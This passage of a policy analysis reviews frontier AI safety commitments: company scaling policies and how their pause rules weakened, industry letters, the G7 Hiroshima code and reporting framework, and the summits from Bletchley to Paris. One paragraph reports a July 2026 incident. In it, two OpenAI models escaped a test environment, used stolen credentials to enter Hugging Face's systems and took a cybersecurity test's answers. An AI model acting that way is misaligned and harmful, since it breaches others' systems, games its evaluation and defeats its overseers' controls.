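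Some of the twelve would have published a frontier safety policy anyway. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that several companies began publishing them in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, starting with Anthropic. For these companies the pledge had little depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense. It probably made more difference to companies such as Naver and G42, which had no such policy before the summit.

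Publishing a framework also demands little of a company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve documents and found their commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent.

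The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scorecard is more recent and covers the promise to stop in more detail. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table combines their findings on safety frameworks with METR's list of signatories.

| Company | Signed the Seoul pledge | Published a framework | Reviewers' view of its stopping rule | Grade for frameworks |
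|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Now a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Requirements can change if competitors act differently | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | Yes | Earlier pause commitments voided in effect | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Pause commitments weakened | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Thresholds "effectively non-binding" | D |
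| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | No framework | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No framework | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No framework | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No framework | F |

The reviewers judged that none of the five frameworks still contains a firm rule for stopping. The scorecard covers only five of the twelve companies with frameworks and omits Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

The grades should be read with some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers add the safety controls each use requires. A different panel might well have graded more generously. But the choice of panel does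 not affect whether a company has published a framework, or the fact that several frameworks now make their requirements depend on what competitors do.

An incident in July 2026 tested one of these rules. Two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of an internal test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to a cybersecurity test on which OpenAI was evaluating them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the threshold was crossed. It deactivated and encrypted the research model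 and restricted researchers' access to it. That may have been a sensible response, but nobody outside the company could establish whether the policy had required a pause, because the pledge leaves that decision to OpenAI.

### Why a promise to pause wore away

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other developers followed its example. Under the policy, Anthropic could train and release more capable models only after putting certain safeguards in place. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since then, five of them from February 2026 or later. The February version, 3.0, replaced binding unilateral commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, including one to consider a pause. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own.

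Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Its leaders have not become less worried. In a 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 per cent.

Invented figures can again illustrate the argument. Suppose that five developers are considering a six-month pause, and that each one that pauses makes the world safer by an amount worth 0.6 to each of the five. If all five pause, customers wait and each developer loses 1 but gains 3 in safety, so each is better off by 2. If one pauses alone, its customers go elsewhere and it loses 5 but gains only 0.6, a net loss of 4.4. If four have already paused, the fifth gets safety worth 2.4 by carrying on, plus many of their customers,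 compared with a net gain of 2 if it joins them. So no developer wants to go first, and once the other four have paused, the last is tempted to keep working.

A pledge to pause only if the others do removes the risk of losing 4.4, but it makes a pause much less likely. If each of the other four is 80 per cent likely to agree and to be able to prove that it has stopped, the chance that all four do so is about 41 per cent. Conditional promises can still work when everyone knows the terms, as in Gilligan's model, but the developers have not yet settled theirs. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute objected that the proposals did not define what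 would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and that no company had offered to move first.

Its reviewers blamed Anthropic in particular for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". They also found that all the developers had a version of the same escape clause, under which "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". If every developer may lower its safeguards to match the least careful competitor, that competitor sets the standard for the whole club, as under the weakest-link rule.

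Anthropic's decision has some merit, because a promise that the company would have broken under pressure protected nobody, and governments may be better off knowing that they cannot rely on one. But the old policy gave employees and journalists a fixed standard to hold the company to, and the new one gives them much less. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Several of its reviewers described both Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors, and as risking an irreversible loss of control. If they are right, promises to pause matter most when they come from these two companies.

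On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed in an essay that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). A leading developer can therefore slow down somewhat without a binding promise. But six weeks is short, and the company alone decided when to resume.

### The turn towards governments

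By the summer of 2026 many people at the companies had concluded that only governments could solve the problem of who goes first. On 28 July employees of several frontier developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment.

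The signatories worried about companies using AI to automate the development of its successors, which might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing this work, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. For the five developers above, this would mean a way to verify that all of them had stopped, so that none had to trust its rivals.

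The industry as a whole was less united. Four days earlier, Microsoft had led a letter defending models with public weights (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Nvidia and Amazon were among the 235 companies behind it, and OpenAI signed later. The signatories argued that outsiders cannot detect every failure in a closed model, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. Anthropic did not sign, and warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, although it denied ever seeking a ban on open weights. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic had all signed the Seoul commitments, which do not address whether a company may publish a model's weights once it judges the risks tolerable.

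*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compared the plans for regulation that the heads of the three leading developers had each published. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. All three cited the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and wanted the rules to apply only to the few most powerful models. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could block a release outright. Hassabis proposed a standards body that would develop risk tests and apply them before a model's general release.

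The US government took part on voluntary terms. In May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In August leading developers agreed to a framework for government review of frontier models, but the White House kept its contents private. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would know the details, and smaller developers complained about this.

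On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public accord at the White House. Its main steps, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), were robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. The companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it, and that it was a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed. None of the reported steps commits a company to stop work on a dangerous model, so the accord is weaker in that respect than the Seoul text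 of 2024.

In 2026, US officials used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies obeyed at once, which suggests that they can pause when they have to. But Nolan described the process as having few rules and little transparency, and companies cannot plan their safety work around thresholds they have never seen.

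The developers then pressed harder for legislation. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei's essay of 30 November suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the companies. He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one, and a government power to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI. Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal in September.

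### The charge of regulatory capture

In late November, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, criticized Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford. Sacks argued that a large developer with a single family of models could absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but the many small companies that adapt models for particular businesses could not. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he had already asked in September why developers needed Washington's permission to slow down.

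The argument about permission is weaker than it sounds. Any one developer can slow down, as Anthropic did for six weeks, but an agreement among rivals to hold back their products is hard to sustain without outside enforcement, for the reasons given in the five-developer example. Such an agreement could also expose the companies to lawsuits under US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

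The argument about costs is stronger. Suppose that compliance costs 20 million dollars a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of 20 billion, but 40 per cent for a firm with revenue of 50 million. The developers answer that their rules would apply only to the most powerful models, which would spare the small firm. That works only if small models are harmless, and safety advocates reply to Sacks that some are not, especially models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. So lawmakers have to choose between rules that small firms may be unable to afford and rules that leave some dangerous models uncovered. Public money for testing small developers' models would ease that choice, much as the ozone fund paid poorer countries' costs of switching chemicals.

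Some of the proposals do not look like capture. A compulsory wait before using a new model to build its successor would disadvantage the leading developers most, because competitors would have time to catch up. It would be odd for Anthropic to request this if it wanted only to protect its lead.

Other critics accept the need for rules but object to who is drafting them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei wanted the government to require practices that Anthropic already follows, which would give it an advantage. He focused on the evaluators Amodei would place inside each company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. Karpf expected that evaluators without that backing would either earn industry salaries paid by the industry, or earn far less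 and eventually apply for jobs at the companies they were checking. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Amodei's November proposal for audits and evaluators required by law partly answers this objection, though a law would still have to settle who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them.

Who drafts the rules matters well beyond the United States. Mistral objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral has a commercial interest in saying so, and it came last in the scorecard, but the complaint describes the August framework fairly well. A government with no frontier developer could just as fairly make the same complaint, since its citizens would share the risk and had no part in either text. Under the Seoul commitments, companies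 are asked to take advice on thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments, but are not required to consult other governments.

The developers' club also has no power over companies outside it. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, and Zhipu signed without publishing a framework. The kind of US law Amodei wants would make the American developers' promises legally binding, but it could reach the Chinese companies only through their US sales, and it would not stop anyone from downloading their models. Amodei's September plan therefore also called for coordination between the United States and China, which companies cannot arrange on their own.

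## The G7 from Hiroshima to Evian

Governments, unlike rival companies, can compel AI developers to be careful, and most of the leading frontier developers work under a G7 government. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A safety rule that all seven G7 members enforced would therefore have wide reach.

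The G7 is also a good test of whether small membership keeps a subject on the agenda. Its seven member countries, with the European Union, have issued leaders' texts on AI every year since 2023, and every member must consent to each one. Membership has not changed in that time, although the chair rotates annually and the United States changed president in January 2025.

### The Hiroshima code

At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). eNCA's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* reported that its subjects ranged from copyright to disinformation, so the Hiroshima AI Process did not begin with catastrophic risk. Five months later it had produced eleven voluntary guiding principles and a longer code of conduct that turns them into actions for developers. On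 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 (2023) leaders endorsed both documents and called on developers to apply the code.

Seven of the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* concern finding, reporting or reducing risks. Under these, developers should test their systems before and after release, publish the results of safety evaluations, tell other developers and governments about dangerous capabilities, and protect model weights from theft. The other four cover labelling AI-generated content, applying AI to problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the use of personal data and copyrighted work.

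The first action lists seven kinds of risk. Three match or come close to the frontier safety priorities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list does not mention "loss of control", but it covers part of that problem, since a model that copies itself would be hard to shut down. The fourth risk is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", which is well short of a worldwide catastrophe. The other three are risks to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure; bias and breaches of privacy; and threats to democratic values.

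The code's wording leaves developers wide discretion. They should give these risks attention "as appropriate". They should not build or release systems that pose substantial risks to safety, but nobody has defined "substantial", and the code has no thresholds like those that companies promised at Seoul seven months later. The code also added little for American developers. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised it for building on promises that companies had made at the White House in July 2023, and *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) quotes Anthropic saying that the code would inform its practices "alongside the White House Commitments". The code probably added more for developers in Japan or Germany, which had made no such promises.

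In May 2024 Japan created a Friends Group for governments outside the G7 that support the process. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by an advocacy group that is one of the process's partner organisations, counted 66 countries and regions in it by March 2026. Both the Friends Group and the Climate Club, which the G7 started, grew quickly because joining commits a government to very little. The group gives the code wider government support and some legitimacy, but brings hardly any more frontier developers under it, since few of the new members host one.

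### What a reporter risks

In 2024 the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that collects data and sets policy standards, to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations that summer and opened the finished version in February 2025. It has 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk evaluation and information security to research spending.

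The pilot version, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), reprinted the code's list of risks and asked organisations how they identify them, what tests they run, when they run them, and whether they test in a secure environment. These questions concern a developer's methods more than its test results, so an organisation could answer all of them without revealing whether its latest model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon.

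By November 2025, 24 organisations had reported. Nine were Japanese, seven American, two Canadian and two German, with one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, although all three governments had endorsed the code. The 24 included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school. By May 2026 the total had risen only to 25.

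Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of them. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or scores. Most organisations did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. Some of the companies under the closest public scrutiny gave the least detail and pointed readers to their policy documents instead. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework submitted a report.

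The OECD, which runs the framework, took a more favourable view in *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which was based on the first 20 reports. It noted that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that several organisations had found the exercise useful for getting their lawyers, engineers and executives to talk to one another. Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty. The worry is reasonable, but without a ranking or at least some outside comparison, a careful developer gains little from giving better answers.

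An organisation faces almost no consequences for a poor answer. The OECD's staff check that it is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether its answers are true. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation that completes the form appears on a public list, but being listed does not certify its conduct. The OECD may remove it for failing to report within a year, ignoring a request for more information, giving inaccurate information, or acting in a way that contradicts its report.

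Because of the last two grounds, the system's only penalty may perversely fall on developers that make specific promises. Suppose one developer reports that it tests every model for help with biological weapons at three stages of training, and another reports that it tests "where appropriate". If both skip a test, the OECD could remove the first for contradicting its report but would have no case against the second.

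An open-ended question about risk also lets a company choose which risks to discuss. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that conflict with what people intended. The sample excluded several leading developers because they were not publicly listed. The study recommends that reporting frameworks ask companies which risks they face and which safeguards address each one.

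Saeri and colleagues also give a reason not to dismiss weak reporting too early. Companies disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily and inconsistently until a common framework appeared in 2017 and governments later made reporting compulsory. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report emissions, the companies cut theirs by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. The Hiroshima framework could become the basis for a similar law, though no G7 government has yet made it compulsory.

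Changes to the reporting framework have so far aimed to include a wider range of companies. On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, a simpler form that suits small and medium-sized firms and has separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not on the launch list, although any of them could still report. Reports from small firms may help their customers, but the catastrophic risks of frontier AI depend on perhaps a dozen developers, and the new version does nothing to make those developers' reports more exact.

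### How the leaders' texts changed

| Leaders' text | Loss of control | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Cyberattack | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, statement and code | Not by name, but self-replicating models | Yes | Yes | Risk management by developers |
| June 2024, Apulia, AI section | No | No | No | Governance, jobs, small firms, access for poorer countries |
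| June 2025, Kananaskis | No | No | No | Adoption, energy |
| June 2026, Evian, growth statement and call on minors | No | No | A request that cyber experts share information | Trade and growth; child safety |

The change began at the summit in Apulia, Italy, less than eight months after the code. Of the nine paragraphs on AI in the G7 communiqué, three concern governance, including the Hiroshima process and cooperation between the members' AI institutes. Five concern public services, work, small firms, labour and competition, and the digital divide. The leaders promised to manage risks but listed no catastrophic ones. In a separate paragraph, they set up a contact group on semiconductor supply.

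At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 moved much further from AI safety. In their statement on AI for prosperity, the G7 (2025) leaders made commitments under four headings: the use of AI in government, its use by small firms, its energy needs, and partnerships with developing countries. The word "risks" occurs once, referring to the chance that poorer countries will miss out on the technology. The leaders had called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 they changed the phrase to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy". They mentioned the Hiroshima process mainly as a way of helping small firms win their customers' trust.

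CAIDP had raised loss of control with the leaders two weeks before the summit, asking them to support an obligation to shut down AI systems that evade human control, but nothing like it appears in the text. Lack of room for a list of dangers doesn't explain the difference from 2023, because the leaders attached a detailed annex in 2025 too, and it was a roadmap for adopting AI.

The amount of G7 text on AI is a poor guide to how much attention the group gives frontier safety. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reports that digital matters made up 47 per cent of all commitments at Kananaskis, a share that had risen since 2009. The leaders had never given AI so much attention, but none of it went to catastrophic risk.

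The leaders adopted nine declarations at Evian in France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph out of twelve on frontier AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the technology's opportunities and "potential risks", including those for banks, productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information because of recent advances in frontier models. Four of the twelve paragraphs mention supply chains, mostly for energy, fertiliser and critical technologies. Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima process in the leaders' texts, although the OECD had launched the new reporting form less than three weeks earlier.

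The G7 leaders devoted a whole declaration to child safety, the *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026). They asked companies to give chatbots protective default settings for children, check users' ages and remove sexual deepfakes. Many parents would rank these harms above any on the Hiroshima list. Bitter treats one sentence of the declaration, on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, as evidence of cooperation on frontier AI. In the declaration, however, those evaluations are meant to measure a model's effect on the safety of minors.

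### Access to American models

The US order suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came five days before the summit closed. Anthropic shut the models down worldwide without notice, and other G7 governments saw that they too could lose access overnight. Euronews (2026) reported that the decision was a major concern during the leaders' talks on AI.

This led to the idea of "trusted partners". techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), drawing on Reuters, described a scheme in which approved countries or companies could use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Access to models is one benefit a club could offer in return for accepting safety rules. But the reported scheme made access conditional on trust between allies, and the article mentioned no safety duties for partners.

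France also brought in Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries, and all five supported the call on minors. Only Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the growth statement with the paragraph on frontier AI, although Brazil and India may well have objected to something other than that paragraph, in a text mostly about trade. For the first time, heads of AI companies joined the leaders for a working session. Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026) names Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and Tanner and colleagues add executives from Meta, Mistral and Salesforce. According to Bitter, every G7 country had at least one of its leading AI companies represented. He reads this as a sign that the other six did not want to depend on the United States.

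China was absent, as it always is from the G7, so the members could have agreed on frontier safety without bargaining with their main rival. But the talks turned to which of them could use the models.

### Why the subject changed

The change of US administration, the most common explanation, fits the timing of Kananaskis, the first summit after President Trump's return, but the Biden administration had already agreed to the Apulia text, which also left out the catastrophic risks. Tanner and colleagues describe the Trump administration's AI policy as voluntary, focused on security and putting adoption first. Yet that administration was concerned about catastrophic risks too, since it had just taken two models off the market because of them. It seems to have preferred to deal with these risks at home, by its own orders, and to discuss trade and access with its allies.

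The host's choice better explains what replaced frontier safety. Japan, which held the chair in 2023, wanted rules for generative AI. Italy announced an AI hub for development, and Canada launched a competition for ideas on using AI in government. In the French G7 Presidency's *G7 France* (2026), a May communiqué on education, France described protecting minors online as a cause it was championing throughout its year in the chair. A pre-summit book, also called *G7 France*, had predicted that Evian would focus on AI safety and strong international governance. The French government could choose a different focus without persuading anyone to change a rule, because the chair sets the programme. This is close to agenda capture, even if the French cause was a good one.

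When one member wants a topic dropped, the unanimity rule limits how much of it the others can restore. At a meeting of digital ministers in May 2026, the energy use of AI was a sticking point with the United States. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that the final text covered energy consumption but no other environmental effects. Unanimity alone cannot explain the drift, because the same rule applied in 2023, when the members agreed on a list that included nuclear weapons and self-replicating models. But it gives great weight to a change of position by any one member, especially the United States, which has the leading developers. Cyberattack is the only frontier risk that left a trace at Evian, and it was the one that most worried Washington at the time.

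Commercial interest probably helped adoption more than it hurt safety. Every member wants its own AI companies, and a roadmap for small firms is uncontroversial. But the child-safety declaration asks companies to spend money on age checks and moderation, which they would hardly have chosen to do themselves. In 2026, the heads of the three leading developers were also more willing than most G7 governments to talk publicly about catastrophic risk.

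A more charitable reading is that the leaders had moved the subject to the AI summits. They welcomed the Bletchley summit in 2023, and in 2024 they promised to build on the results of the Seoul summit. If those summits were dealing with catastrophic risk, the G7 had less reason to address it too. This would explain the Apulia text quite well, but it is less convincing for the later ones, which do not mention work on these risks in any other forum.

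### The case for the G7

The G7's defenders can fairly point to its speed. It went from first mentioning generative AI to issuing a code of conduct in five months, and the code covered weapons and cyber risks before 28 countries met at Bletchley. A body of 193 states could hardly have moved that fast. The OECD could then build on the code, and dozens of other governments endorsed the process without having to negotiate their own text.

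Work on the reporting framework began under Italy in 2024 and has also outlasted two changes of chair and a change of US president, because the OECD runs it regardless of the host's interest. That supports the view that a standing secretariat protects a subject better than a short list of members does. The protection was only partial, since the framework's new version is better at accommodating small firms than at testing large ones, and the leaders stopped mentioning it. They had promised in 2023 to review the code as the technology changed, but CAIDP's chronology, which runs to the spring of 2026, records no revision.

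The paragraph on frontier AI at Evian shows that G7 members could still respond to a danger they all felt. Within days of a security scare, the leaders gave existing committees a task, and information about cyberattacks is useful to everyone who receives it. But they asked for discussion and best practices, set no deadline, placed no duty on any developer, and left out weapons and loss of control.

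New members cannot explain this record, because the G7 admitted none. Partner countries arrived as guests in the last of the four years, after two successive texts had already omitted catastrophic risks. A larger forum might have dropped them too. But less than three weeks after Evian, all 193 UN members could attend the Geneva Dialogue, where safe and trustworthy AI was one of four fixed themes, and no single host could have replaced it with its own priority. A small group of allies can change the subject at least as easily as a large group, because a new chair needs only six other governments to go along.

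## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The G7 dropped catastrophic risk from its leaders' texts even though it admitted no new members. The AI summits, by comparison, did grow. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, and 28 countries signed its declaration. The fourth was held in New Delhi in February 2026, and 89 countries endorsed its declaration, which does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

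| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Catastrophic risks named | Task left for the next summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Loss of control; misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Proposals for risk thresholds |
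| Paris, February 2025 | 58 to 61, by different counts | Refused | Signed | None | None on frontier safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Signed | Signed | None | None on frontier safety |

The drafts and guest lists give reasons to doubt that the extra members weakened the focus on safety, at least at the Paris summit.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain limited the first summit to 100 people, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. But it invited more than just rich or like-minded countries. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia among the signatories, as well as the whole G7.

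Several paragraphs of the declaration concern fairness, privacy and help for developing countries. On frontier models, the signatories saw substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from failures of control, and they worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They set no tests or limits, but resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, develop policies at home and meet again in 2024. The declaration had almost no depth by Downs and colleagues' measure, but it had great reach because the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, both signed a text acknowledging these dangers.

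South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024, which produced two main government texts. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on the first day, and ministers of 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on the second. Compared with Bletchley, the ministers' list gained Mexico and New Zealand and lost Brazil, China and Ireland. Chinese officials took part in the discussions, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China did not sign the Seoul texts but did not rule out signing later ones.

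The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, issued at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. It described two severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Seoul was the only summit at which governments set themselves a specific task on catastrophic risk with a target date. In the same week as the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds.

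China did not sign the sharper text, which fits the view that a friendlier group can agree on more. But one change of membership is weak evidence, and India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia signed the paragraph on weapons.

The range of subjects had meanwhile begun to widen, nine months before the membership did. The ministers gave "innovation" and "inclusivity" their own headings alongside safety, and seven of the 13 paragraphs under the three headings fall under those two. The seven cover small firms, energy use, digital skills and the interests of developing countries.

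### How Paris changed the subject

France named its meeting the AI Action Summit and made India co-chair. The five planned workstreams were public goods, work, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security" (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a scheme to pay for computing power in developing countries, and a world AI organisation that would set binding standards. But she dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", as Transformer's *Leaked* reported.

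The French government also invited far more people, and more than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries. CSIS judged that this made consensus much harder but helped France to attract investors. The government announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Euronews summed up the hosts' message as "open for business".

The organisers controlled the venue and programme as well as the text. Banners in the main hall promoted science over "science fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. The programme had no place for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes participants presenting those frameworks in hotels around the city and discussing the International AI Safety Report in a back room. The Bletchley governments had commissioned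 that report, a survey of the evidence by about a hundred experts, and it had come out only days earlier.

Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, quotes an early draft of the statement that committed the signatories to "a clear monitoring" of progress on the Seoul pledges. In the final version they merely "note" the pledges. The weaker wording was already in the draft of 30 January that Transformer published, and in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a version dated 7 February. Neither of these two versions mentions thresholds for severe risk, so the work on them that ministers had taken on in Seoul lapsed. The drafters named one danger they would keep addressing, the risk to "information integrity". Their concrete proposals were a platform for public-interest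 AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs.

Counts of the signatories vary. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* counted 60 countries, and CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs. Late additions and different ways of counting the two unions probably explain the gap.

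The exact number of countries that signed the Paris statement matters much less than the absence of the United States. By the UN scientific panel's figures for AI supercomputers, the signatories together had at most a quarter of the computing power. That was perhaps a third of the share held by the signatories of the Seoul statement, though there were twice as many signatories in Paris.

Vice President JD Vance explained the US refusal in his speech, saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The Americans also reportedly disliked the statement's support for multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment (CSIS). Vance warned other governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, read this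 as a veiled warning about China, which had just signed.

Britain gave a nearly opposite reason. Its spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Five months later, Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Britain had founded the summit series, and its complaint was reasonable, since the Seoul ministers had discussed biological weapons and the Paris drafters had not. A footnote in the 7 February version also limits the statement to civil uses of AI, although the drafters described that limit as the practice of earlier summits too.

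Some observers suspected that Britain had refused to sign because the United States had, which Downing Street denied. A trade body for British AI firms welcomed the decision as a way to keep working closely with US partners. Before the summit, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider refusing if the United States did. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to find anything in the text that the government disagreed with.

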